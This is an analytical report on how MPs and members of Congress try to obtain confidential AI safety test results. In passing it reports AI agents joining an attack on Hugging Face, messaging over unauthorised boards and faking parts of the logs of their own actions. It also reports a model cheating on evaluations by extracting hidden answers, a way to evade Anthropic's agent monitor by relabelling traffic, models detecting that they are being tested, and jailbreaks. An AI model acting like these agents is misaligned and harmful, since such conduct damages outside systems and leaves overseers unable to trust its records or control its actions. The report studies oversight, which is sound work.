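However, he did not say which company's agents had taken which actions. An MP would have had to read the companies' and AISI's reports to learn that Mythos 5 had taken nearly all the unauthorised actions in AISI's test. He also left out the loss of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched six days earlier, and did not answer Onwurah's questions about reporting rules or about his confidence in the developers' tests.

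Two of his claims needed explaining. He said that existing good practice would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, and later that every organisation affected had met its own country's cyber security standards. The first claim seems to be about the laboratories running the agents, and the second about the organisations the agents attacked. Together, they imply that meeting the standards does not protect an organisation when a laboratory is careless. Because the statement was written, MPs could not question a minister about this at the dispatch box.

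Byrne, a committee chair, wrote to the minister on 16 September about AI regulation and evidently asked about a letter on the subject to Cabinet colleagues. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not sent one but had written an article in The Times, which he enclosed. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The reply did not mention AISI's tests.

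### The October hearing

AISI appeared before the committee on 13 October, about three months after the first request. By then the committee had become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, after a new ministry. On 12 October, Narayan had announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not name the others. Asked about access, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on other countries' technology.

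The committee called three panels. First, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety. MPs then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how the companies worked with AISI. AISI and senior government officials came last, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The order suited MPs, who could not see the test results themselves, because each later panel had to answer the one before it.

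The former employees described commercial pressure, and contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from speaking out. The developers said they would not release unsafe models. But each company sets its own safety thresholds and decides for itself whether a model meets them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Companies that tell MPs their models are safe may therefore be using different standards.

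The officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act. Byrne emphasised this afterwards, along with the companies' disagreement about what rules they needed. Neither he nor the committee's announcement mentioned any test result from AISI. The witnesses may have described some, but the statements the committee publicised were about who was worried and who was in charge.

### What the committee concluded

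On 18 November the committee published its report. AISI's work is "invaluable", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but it relies on voluntary cooperation and on the institute's ability to attract talented staff. MPs concluded that cooperation does not guarantee three things:

- access to new models before release
- disclosure of incidents
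- action when the public body and the company disagree about whether a model is safe

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 that year, which supported the first point. The second is harder to judge from the record. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all disclosed incidents voluntarily over the summer, but MPs cannot count incidents that a company kept to itself.

The third point is the most interesting for a legislator, because Parliament would most need to hear about disagreements between AISI and developers. The MPs did not cite one in their summary. There may have been no serious disagreement, or AISI may have settled its disagreements privately, as it does most matters with developers. A committee that sees neither the findings nor the companies' replies cannot tell which explanation is right.

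MPs identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including no legal powers to access models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no compulsory incident reporting. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee also found that outside evaluators had no guaranteed access and that reporting arrangements were fragmented. The committee asked for a new law and a regulator separate from AISI.

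The ten gaps do not include Parliament's own lack of access to AISI's findings. The committee came closest to raising this when it said that Parliament, companies and the public were entitled to know who sets the limits on AI risk and "on what evidence". Its opening paragraphs on the dangers cite its hearings and a speech by the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, all of which were public.

By convention, the government replies to a select committee within two months, so a reply would be due by mid-January 2027. The committee is keeping its inquiry open and has promised to return to unanswered questions. Narayan's July offer to share more detail of AISI's evaluations would be an obvious place to start.

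## What can the US Congress find out?

A congressional committee can order companies and government departments to hand over documents, whereas a British select committee cannot compel a department headed by a secretary of state to do so. American legislators should therefore find it easier than MPs to learn what happened when the government tested an unreleased model. But in 2025 and 2026 they made little visible use of these powers to examine CAISI. Members wrote letters, argued about the centre's budget and often learned of its troubles from the press.

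### What the law lets Congress see

The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not authorize officials to withhold information from Congress. CAISI can cite a developer's commercial secrets to refuse a journalist's request, but it cannot use that exemption to refuse a congressional committee.

The Justice Department reads this provision as covering the House, the Senate and their committees, but not members acting alone. On that reading, a senator who writes to CAISI out of personal interest has no more right to a document than any other citizen. Officials may still answer, because the senator votes on their budget, but they can choose what to send.

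Committees can also issue subpoenas, which are binding orders to testify or produce documents. Many House chairs can issue one on their own, while Senate chairs usually need a vote or the agreement of the other party's senior member. The majority party holds the chairs, so the minority can rarely compel anyone to testify or produce documents. A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, request information from an agency, but the courts have never settled whether members can enforce these requests.

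The House or Senate can hold someone who defies a subpoena in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute. Companies have more reason to fear this than officials do, because the president can claim executive privilege over some advice and internal discussions, and the department does not prosecute officials who withhold documents on his instructions. Most disputes with officials end in compromise, sometimes after years.

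The threat of prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act is a weaker obstacle than it looks. In 1976 a federal appeals court refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee Ashland Oil's confidential figures on its gas reserves. Judges in such cases have presumed that committees will handle secrets responsibly. An official would have good legal cover for giving a CAISI report to a committee that formally requested it, but much less for passing it to a single friendly member.

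Members of Congress do not need security clearances to see classified material, though the executive branch decides what they need to know. Their staff do need clearances, and a member without a cleared technical adviser would struggle to judge a classified AI test involving biological weapons. The intelligence committees have the strongest claim to this information, because the law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. But officials could argue that testing a company's chatbot is not an intelligence activity.

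That argument has mattered more since the executive order of June 2026, which told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. As Budd noted in his letter to the White House, the NSA's director decides when to share these assessments with developers and researchers. If the NSA does more of the testing, Congress will depend more on its intelligence committees, which do most of their work in private, and less on the science and commerce committees that oversee NIST.

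The House intelligence committee has approved a bill that would write the NSA's AI Security Center into law and strengthen the sharing of information about AI threats across government, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. The bill would also forbid intelligence agencies to conceal financial information from the committees, which suggests that its drafters do not trust the existing duty to keep the committees informed.

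Officials often satisfy a committee with a private briefing for members or staff. They can arrange one quickly and speak more frankly than at a hearing. But members may leave without a document they can quote, compare with the company's account or show to an independent expert.

### What Congress has received

No public record shows that CAISI gave a congressional committee unpublished test results for a named American model in 2025 or 2026. A committee may have received such results in a private briefing, since committees don't always announce these briefings.

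CAISI came up at two House hearings in 2026. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and does not run the tests, answered for the administration at both. In January Jay Obernolte, a Republican who chairs a science subcommittee, told him that CAISI's evaluations were essential to "creating a regulatory toolbox" for agencies that oversee particular industries. Kratsios agreed that Congress should put the centre into law but wanted it to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The key moments Lima-Strong (2026) picked out in *Transcript* were about state AI laws, foreign regulation, the government's stakes in technology companies and its use of xAI's chatbot Grok.

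By July Kratsios was more enthusiastic about testing. The day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, he told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" and needed to recruit experts to work temporarily in government. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports no discussion of what the tests had found.

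Congress knows most about the centre's funding, which stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026. Members can use that figure to judge whether the centre is small for its job, but they cannot learn from it which models the centre tested or how those models performed.

Members' letters are the other main record of what Congress has tried to learn. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that on 1 August 2025 seven Republican senators, led by Ted Budd, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, how Chinese developers might be passing Americans' data to China's military and intelligence services. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2025) was mainly about DeepSeek. Two months later CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which gave the senators a public report on the company that worried them. The letter may have made no difference, because the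 president's AI Action Plan had already told the centre to study Chinese models.

Letters about American models and the treatment of CAISI have produced less. Budd's June 2026 letter relied on a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", but did not ask to see the unpublished results himself.

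*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that officials had ordered the halt while they implemented the June executive order. In August the White House said it had completed the order's testing framework, but the Associated Press reported in November that the centre was still not publishing. Either officials considered work on the order unfinished, or the halt had taken on another purpose.

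In his August letter, the House Democrat Ro Khanna also asked Lutnick to explain the halt, the departure of two directors and the removal of information about CAISI's agreements with companies. He cited press reports for all three events and asked for answers by 1 September. It is not clear whether Lutnick replied. In May, the Commerce Department had taken down a section of its website about testing with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation, according to Transformer. The Journal's sources said the White House ordered the removal.

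Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August about the export controls that had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. The government had cited a national security concern without disclosing what it was, and the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak. Officials and the company then negotiated privately for 18 days. The senators argued that officials who use powers delegated by Congress must keep it fully informed (U.S. Senate, 2026).

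The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Among their nine questions, they wanted to know:

- which agencies evaluate models and decide whether to restrict them, and what part CAISI plays
- how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk
- how officials record the changes to a model that they ask a company to make, including informal requests

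In their nine questions, the senators did not ask for the test results on the two models. Their question about records could matter most in the long run, because a committee can only subpoena records that exist. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, the administration had not disclosed who had seen its secret testing framework, so the senators may not have known whether any of their colleagues had read it.

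Khanna and the five senators were in the minority, and Budd was not writing as a committee chair. Lutnick and the White House could legally ignore all of them.

The White House's growing control of the centre could make it harder for Congress to find out about the testing. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help run the centre, according to a report by The Information summarised by CNA. Under the plan reported in October, three senior officials from the centre would answer to those two men. A president can claim privilege more convincingly over advice prepared for the White House than over a technical report at NIST. But the Senate confirms both Kratsios and Cairncross, and people in such posts normally testify. That autumn, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote about AI safety to Kratsios and the director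 of national intelligence, but not to Lutnick, whose department formally runs the testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement.

### A yearly report, if the bill passes

No statute establishes CAISI, so it has no standing legal duty of its own to report its findings to Congress. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would create such a duty. He introduced it on 18 June 2026 with Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and three other Republicans, including Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee. The committee approved it 29–0 a week later and sent it to the full House. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

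The draft of 16 June, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Each year, within 90 days of the president's budget, the commerce secretary would have to send a report to the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee. It would cover:

- the centre's budget, goals and measures of success
- its consultations with other departments and the intelligence agencies
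- how American AI compares with that of foreign adversaries
- gaps in its staff
- new or expected AI abilities that could affect national or economic security

The last item is the closest to test results, but the secretary could satisfy it with a general description that named no model or company. The draft does not require the secretary to list the models tested, the developers that refused access or the flaws that a developer declined to fix. The centre's director could send assessments and recommendations directly to two White House bodies, the National Security Council and Kratsios's office. Congress would get the secretary's annual report. It would also get a study of the centre's place in the Commerce Department, with recommendations on its powers and funding, if the secretary chose to carry one out.

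The director could publish any evaluation but would not have to. Information a developer gave the centre would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and nobody could make it public without the developer's consent. Governments could not use it to regulate the developer's related activities.

Those restrictions concern public disclosure and regulation, so they would not clearly stop a committee from reading the information. But if the committee found something alarming, it would have to decide whether to publish it against the company's wishes. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings, so the greater risk would be that developers stop cooperating.

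The committee replaced this draft with a version containing what it called conforming and technical changes, so details may differ. It also adopted an amendment from George Whitesides, a Democrat, that would have the centre assess trends in AI that does its own research, the subject AISI's directors raised with the British prime minister. Obernolte proposed amendments to raise the authorised funding from $20 million a year to $100 million and to lift the draft's cap of 15 expert hires. According to Roll Call, he withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. The centre's duties would expire five years after the bill became law.

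Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have also introduced a broader bill that would authorise CAISI and override many state AI laws. Independent auditors would get access to companies' materials and report their audits to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The audits would provide much of the evidence Congress lacks, but committees would have to ask CAISI for them unless the law also gave committees a right to see them. Democrats objected to overriding state laws and Republicans to new regulation, so the narrower bill looks more likely to pass.

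### Asking the company instead

Senators who wanted to know how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July had OpenAI's account and an outside assessment, but no published findings from CAISI. For the outside assessment, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from the company. They reported that more than 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully faked parts of the record of their own actions, though on a small scale.

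The researchers mainly examined the period from 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The researchers did not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing.

Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September to announce an investigation. He claimed that OpenAI knew its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. This claim goes further than the outside assessment, and the documents he requested could confirm or refute it. His 16 questions covered why the company had continued the tests, every occasion since its founding when its agents had compromised a test environment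 or an outside system, and how it protected personal information. He also asked for records of its policies and procedures and set a deadline of 1 October for the full response, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model, which was involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity, and that the assessors could not question it. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). It is unclear how much more OpenAI sent Hawley by his deadline. His letter was a request, so a subpoena would have been the next step if the answers were inadequate.

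House members had already asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August, but received only some of them, on 31 August, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Greg Casar, a Democrat, told Altman that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. Mother Jones doubted that OpenAI would comply with Hawley either. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but the late and partial logs support its doubts.

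Access to CAISI's files might not have spared Hawley the trouble. OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that it did not intend to release. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but its agreements are secret, so Congress cannot tell whether they cover models that a company does not plan to release.

The day after Hawley's letter, Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen instead called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. If Altman agreed, a committee could later request that information from the agencies, without depending on the company to choose which logs to send.

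### Stronger powers, fewer answers

Congress has more power than Parliament to obtain the evidence, but there is little public sign that it has learned more.

| | Congress | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the department that runs the institute | A committee can subpoena them, but the president may claim privilege | The Commons can demand them by a vote of the whole House |
| Papers from a developer | A committee can subpoena them | A committee can demand them, but cannot enforce a summons abroad |
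| Classified results | Members can see them if officials agree that they need to | One committee reads secret papers, but its remit does not appear to cover AISI |
| Who answered questions on the institute's work at hearings in 2026 | The White House science director | The AI minister, other officials and AISI |
| Unpublished result for a named American model | None known | None known |

Ministers have to appear before Parliament regularly, which gives it an advantage over Congress. Charlie Maynard, an opposition MP with no power to subpoena anyone, got Narayan to disclose publicly which companies' recent models AISI had evaluated. A House Democrat who wanted the same information from Lutnick in 2026 could write to him and wait for a reply, or hope that a Republican committee chair would call him to a hearing.

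That is about to change, because Democrats won both chambers in November. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January their members will chair the committees and control subpoenas. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, would normally become its chair. A Democrat will replace Hawley as chair of his subcommittee and decide whether to continue his investigation.

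Democrats have not agreed which committee should lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Van Hollen backed a joint House-Senate committee but then lost the Senate leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. Without a single panel, requests for CAISI's results could come from the science, commerce, homeland security or intelligence committees, and officials could dispute how much each needs to see.

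## What is lost when the evidence stays confidential?

Even if MPs and members of Congress had seen every unpublished test result, some of the AI reports and bills they wrote in 2026 would probably have been the same. Legislators can decide whether AI needs new rules without knowing which company did badly in which test. Without that information, though, they are much less able to judge whether a particular company or minister has behaved responsibly.

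### Safeguards that vary between unnamed companies

AISI said its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was meant to show broad trends and not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". But one of the report's main findings on safeguards compared very recent systems, some of which failed against basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break. The UK government acknowledged in its announcement that protection "still varies across companies".

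AISI also explained that differences in how well systems resisted attack usually depended on how much effort and money the company had put into its defences, and which of its products it had chosen to protect best. In data from a public hacking competition, a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI was therefore describing the results of company decisions, but its readers could not find out which companies had made them.

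An MP who read the report could still have acted on parts of it.

| Decision | With the companies' names | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to require a minimum standard from everyone | Possible | Possible |
| Which kinds of misuse a law should cover first | Possible | Possible, because AISI reported that defences were stronger against biological misuse than in other areas |
| Which company to question about weak safeguards | Call the company with the weak result | Call them all, and hear from each that its safeguards are strong |
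| Whether a department should keep using a product | Ask the department about that supplier's result | Ask a general question about security |
| Whether a company has kept its published safety promises | Compare the promise with the result | Rely on the company's own account |
| Whether voluntary cooperation is working | See whether the same company improves after AISI reports a flaw | See only that some systems are better than others |

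The last row could change an MP's vote. AISI's best evidence of progress was the roughly 40-fold difference in the effort its experts needed to break two unnamed systems. If one company made both, it had greatly improved its defences without a law, which is a good argument for leaving the arrangement voluntary. If two companies made them, the difference may show only that one was careful and the other was not, and an MP might reasonably want a law to make the careless one catch up.

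Naming the companies would leave some questions open. AISI measured whether a model would answer harmful requests, and it cautioned that this did not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. A company with a poor result might also have fixed the problem by the time a committee met, but the committee can't ask about that unless it knows which company to ask.

### How selection changes a trend

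Anonymity matters less if legislators can see all the scores. Someone who chooses which scores to publish can determine what readers think is happening.

In this invented example, an institute tests ten models, five in one year and five in the next, by sending every model the same 100 dangerous requests. A model's pass rate is the percentage it refuses. The pass rates are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% in the first year and 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90% in the second.

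| What the institute publishes (invented figures) | First year | Second year | What a reader would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best model | 60% | 90% | Safeguards are improving quickly |
| The average of all five | 40% | 40% | Nothing has changed |
| The average of models that passed at least half the test | 55% | 70% | Safeguards are improving steadily |
| The worst model | 20% | 10% | Safeguards are getting worse |

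Every row is accurate, but only someone who saw all ten scores would realise that one developer had pulled far ahead while most of the others had slipped.

The right score to use depends on the question. For hacking ability, the best score is a sensible choice because how worried people should be depends largely on the most capable model. AISI's charts of dangerous abilities track the best result so far, although this means their lines can never go down. For safeguards, the worst score may matter more, because a criminal refused by one chatbot can try another. AISI warned that progress on safeguards could look "rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and types of misuse it measured.

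Publishing only the best results has distorted a real ranking. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. In a test on the real site, submitting several versions could bring an advantage even when the versions were identical, so part of the gain was luck.

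Developers can also choose which model to run on each test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The problem may be smaller than these cases suggest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and once from benchmarks that none of them had. It found no statistically significant sign that developers had trained for the reported tests or published scores selectively. This is mildly reassuring about public benchmarks, but such a study cannot detect what is missing from confidential government tests.

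Scientists call the tendency for unwelcome results to go unpublished the file-drawer problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators disclose whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and what legal or strategic limits affected publication. Neither institute publishes a full list of its tests, so a legislator cannot tell how many results are unpublished.

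### Checking what developers claim

Companies promise to share their findings more readily than they promise to let anyone repeat the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's safety policy at the time 90% for its commitments to share results with governments, the public and others, but 50% for replication, because it did not require an outsider to repeat the company's tests. A repeated test would help an MP judge whether the findings in Anthropic's summary were right.

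The institutes are among the few organisations that can repeat such tests, so much is lost when they can't report their findings. Other outside evaluators only partly make up for this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods, and some analyses suggest that reporting has worsened.

Outside evaluators who publish have been more open than the institutes about the terms they work under. METR (2026), a non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information. However, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers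 not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Lucas Sato of METR gave a similar account of its earlier report on GPT-5. METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He said these removals had not affected the conclusions.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon promised them editorial independence. Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved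 the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information.

Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Some agreements therefore let developers delay or veto parts of a report. None of these sources describes a developer using that power to suppress a conclusion about safety.

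The pressure may also be subtler, because evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be polite. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

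Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider agreements with an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but the public would know only that an evaluation had happened, not what it found, much as when Google announced that AISI had early access to Gemini 3. They also warn that if developers control the timing, they may invite reviewers mainly when they expect a good result.

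The institutes are better protected than private evaluators in one respect, because governments pay for them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that choose their own evaluators with banks before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get the top rating for a security from one agency would go to another. AISI and CAISI do not depend on developers' fees, but they still depend on developers for access to the models.

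*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends telling the public how much time and access an outside tester had, whether the developer paid, and whether the tester was free to disclose the results. The institutes have disclosed only some of this information. Without seeing the agreements, an MP cannot tell whether AISI has said nothing about a model because the developer objected. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) acknowledges that academic work faces the same limit. Its researchers had to judge evaluators' independence from outward signs because contract terms are undisclosed.

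### Models that stay inside the company

Most outside testing happens because a company is about to release a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model meant only for internal use may never trigger such a test. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was meant only for internal use.

Developers save copies of a model at several points during training, and even a thorough test of the finished model can miss worrying behaviour that was visible in an earlier copy. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, for instance, the share of cases in which the model openly reasoned that it was being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. An evaluator who received only the final version would not have seen the change.

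Some weaknesses are in a company's systems rather than its model. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its internal AI agents. The software covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic and hide it from the software, which few people outside Anthropic could have guessed.

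Legislators know about this flaw because METR published it. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also gave METR non-public information for another report, on internal risks, and let METR publish it without their approval. Companies can evidently accept some disclosure about systems they do not sell. Neither AISI nor CAISI has published a comparable account of a company's internal monitoring, and legislators cannot tell whether either body has been able to examine such monitoring.

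### Warnings that arrive late

Reports can still give legislators useful warnings without naming models or companies. By May 2026, AISI had reported that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than the institute had estimated in December, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

The details went out of date faster. In its December report, AISI said that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. In one simulated network, they could increasingly achieve the first of nine goals, but rarely the second or third. By the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The exercises were different, so the comparison is loose, but an MP who relied on the December report would have been out of date within about four months.

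AISI had access to Mythos before its release, so it probably knew of the change before Parliament did, though how much earlier is not public. A few weeks' notice would make little difference to a bill that takes a year to pass, but it could matter more to a committee deciding whether to summon a minister or ask hospitals and councils how well they could withstand an attack.

### Mistakes that outsiders cannot find

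METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the testers' choices. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

- Counting the cheating as failure gave about 11.3 hours.
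- Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to 11,400.
- Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Because it published all three, other researchers could argue about them. If it had given a minister only the first figure in a private briefing, the minister would have had no reason to suspect that another reasonable method gave a result six times as high.

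AISI's own results also depend on method. Its staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, which raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Outside researchers might have found further improvements, or errors, if they had been able to see the same tests.

Outsiders can check very little of AISI's chemistry and biology testing. AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and it has said that checking the quality of its AI markers remains a significant focus. A biologist who thought the markers were too generous would need to see the questions and answers to prove it.

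AISI publishes a good deal about how it works, including Inspect, its software for running tests. Partly for that reason, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the institute's accountability as "adequate", but it also finds that AISI's arrangements assume developers will cooperate and make no provision for one that does not. Outsiders can test the public software, but they still can't check the result for a particular unreleased model.

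### What did ministers know?

Suppose investigators found that the hackers who attacked the Department for Work and Pensions in November had used a model that AISI had tested. MPs would want to know why nobody had prevented the attack. If AISI had missed the danger, it would need better methods or more time. If it had found the danger and told the developer, which did nothing, Parliament might want a power to stop releases. If it had warned ministers and they had done nothing, MPs might want a resignation.

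Without the test report and the date ministers received it, MPs could not choose between these responses. Their main evidence would be the minister's own account, and the minister would have the most to hide in the last case.

A public body can also fail to answer because it relies on a company for the information. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside contractor for data about an automated system it used. When the state's auditor asked for the data, the agency's response was late and incomplete, which hampered later audits. AISI is in a better position because it runs its own tests and holds the results, though a minister could still cite a confidentiality agreement that MPs had never seen.

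No public evidence shows that a minister ignored a warning from AISI about a named model. That is only weak reassurance, since any such evidence would be in papers that MPs cannot see.

### Are aggregate findings enough?

A defender of the present arrangement could reply that Parliament and Congress make general law, which needs general evidence. AISI has said that its trends give policymakers and the public "a clear view of AI progress". It offered the trends as data for decision-makers and avoided policy recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

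The reply is right about the decision to legislate. AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, which is a reason to consider a legal duty for all developers. The Commons business committee published no unreleased test scores but still recommended a bill and a regulator that could demand independent checks on companies' safety claims, according to the Society for Computers & Law. A law written around one company's bad result might also be obsolete before it took effect.

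Aggregate findings are less useful for deciding what a law should require. Suppose Parliament wanted every model to refuse at least half of the dangerous requests in the invented test. In the second year, three of the five models would fail. A legislator who knew only the best score, 90%, or the average, 40%, could not work that out. All five scores would be enough, and AISI could publish them without names.

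Some supporters of anonymous findings also want more than averages. Kalkar and colleagues propose a tiered system in which policymakers would receive anonymous findings from many evaluations, including recurring failures and trends in performance. Each evaluation would also produce a public statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations.

The reply fails once a law is in force, because someone then has to know which companies are complying. A regulator could hold the names and results on Parliament's behalf, as regulators do in other industries. In November 2026, neither Britain nor the United States had a national regulator to do this for frontier models.

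## Are the reasons for secrecy sound?

Officials and developers give four reasons for keeping test results confidential. Publication could help attackers, expose companies' trade secrets, let developers train their models to pass the tests, or make companies stop volunteering their models for testing. Each reason has some merit, but applies to only part of what an institute learns from a test.

| What an institute could disclose | Would it help attackers? | Would it expose trade secrets? | Could developers train on it? | Might companies withdraw? |
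|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact questions and attack methods | Yes, for weapons and jailbreaks | Only if they reveal a developer's safeguards | Yes | Possibly |
| Raw transcripts of the test | Yes, where the model gave dangerous help | Yes, where they contain the model's reasoning | Yes, because they contain the questions | Yes |
| Scores for a named model | A little, until the developer fixes the flaw | Before release | No | Possibly, if the score is bad |
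| Overall conclusions | No | Before release | No | Possibly, if the conclusion is bad |
| The fact that a test took place | No | Only if the model's existence is secret | No | Unlikely |

### Helping attackers

In February 2024, AISI planned to publish selected results but hold back sensitive and national security information, according to *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024). Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, also cited security in January 2026 when he refused to tell Parliament which companies had given AISI early access to their models.

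Secrecy is easiest to justify for the transcript of a successful attack. When AISI's staff got a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot, the prompts they used might have worked for anyone until the developer fixed the flaw, and the recipe would have stayed dangerous afterwards. Even a list of questions about weapons could show which steps the experts think are hardest.

Publishing safeguard scores that name the company carries a smaller risk. If AISI reported that its testers got past the safeguards on one company's chatbot in ten minutes and another's in seven hours, a criminal would know which to try first. But criminals can already make that comparison by testing products on sale, which most MPs cannot do. AISI could also wait to publish until the developer had fixed the flaw. Some risk would remain, because AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so some weaknesses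 may never be fixed.

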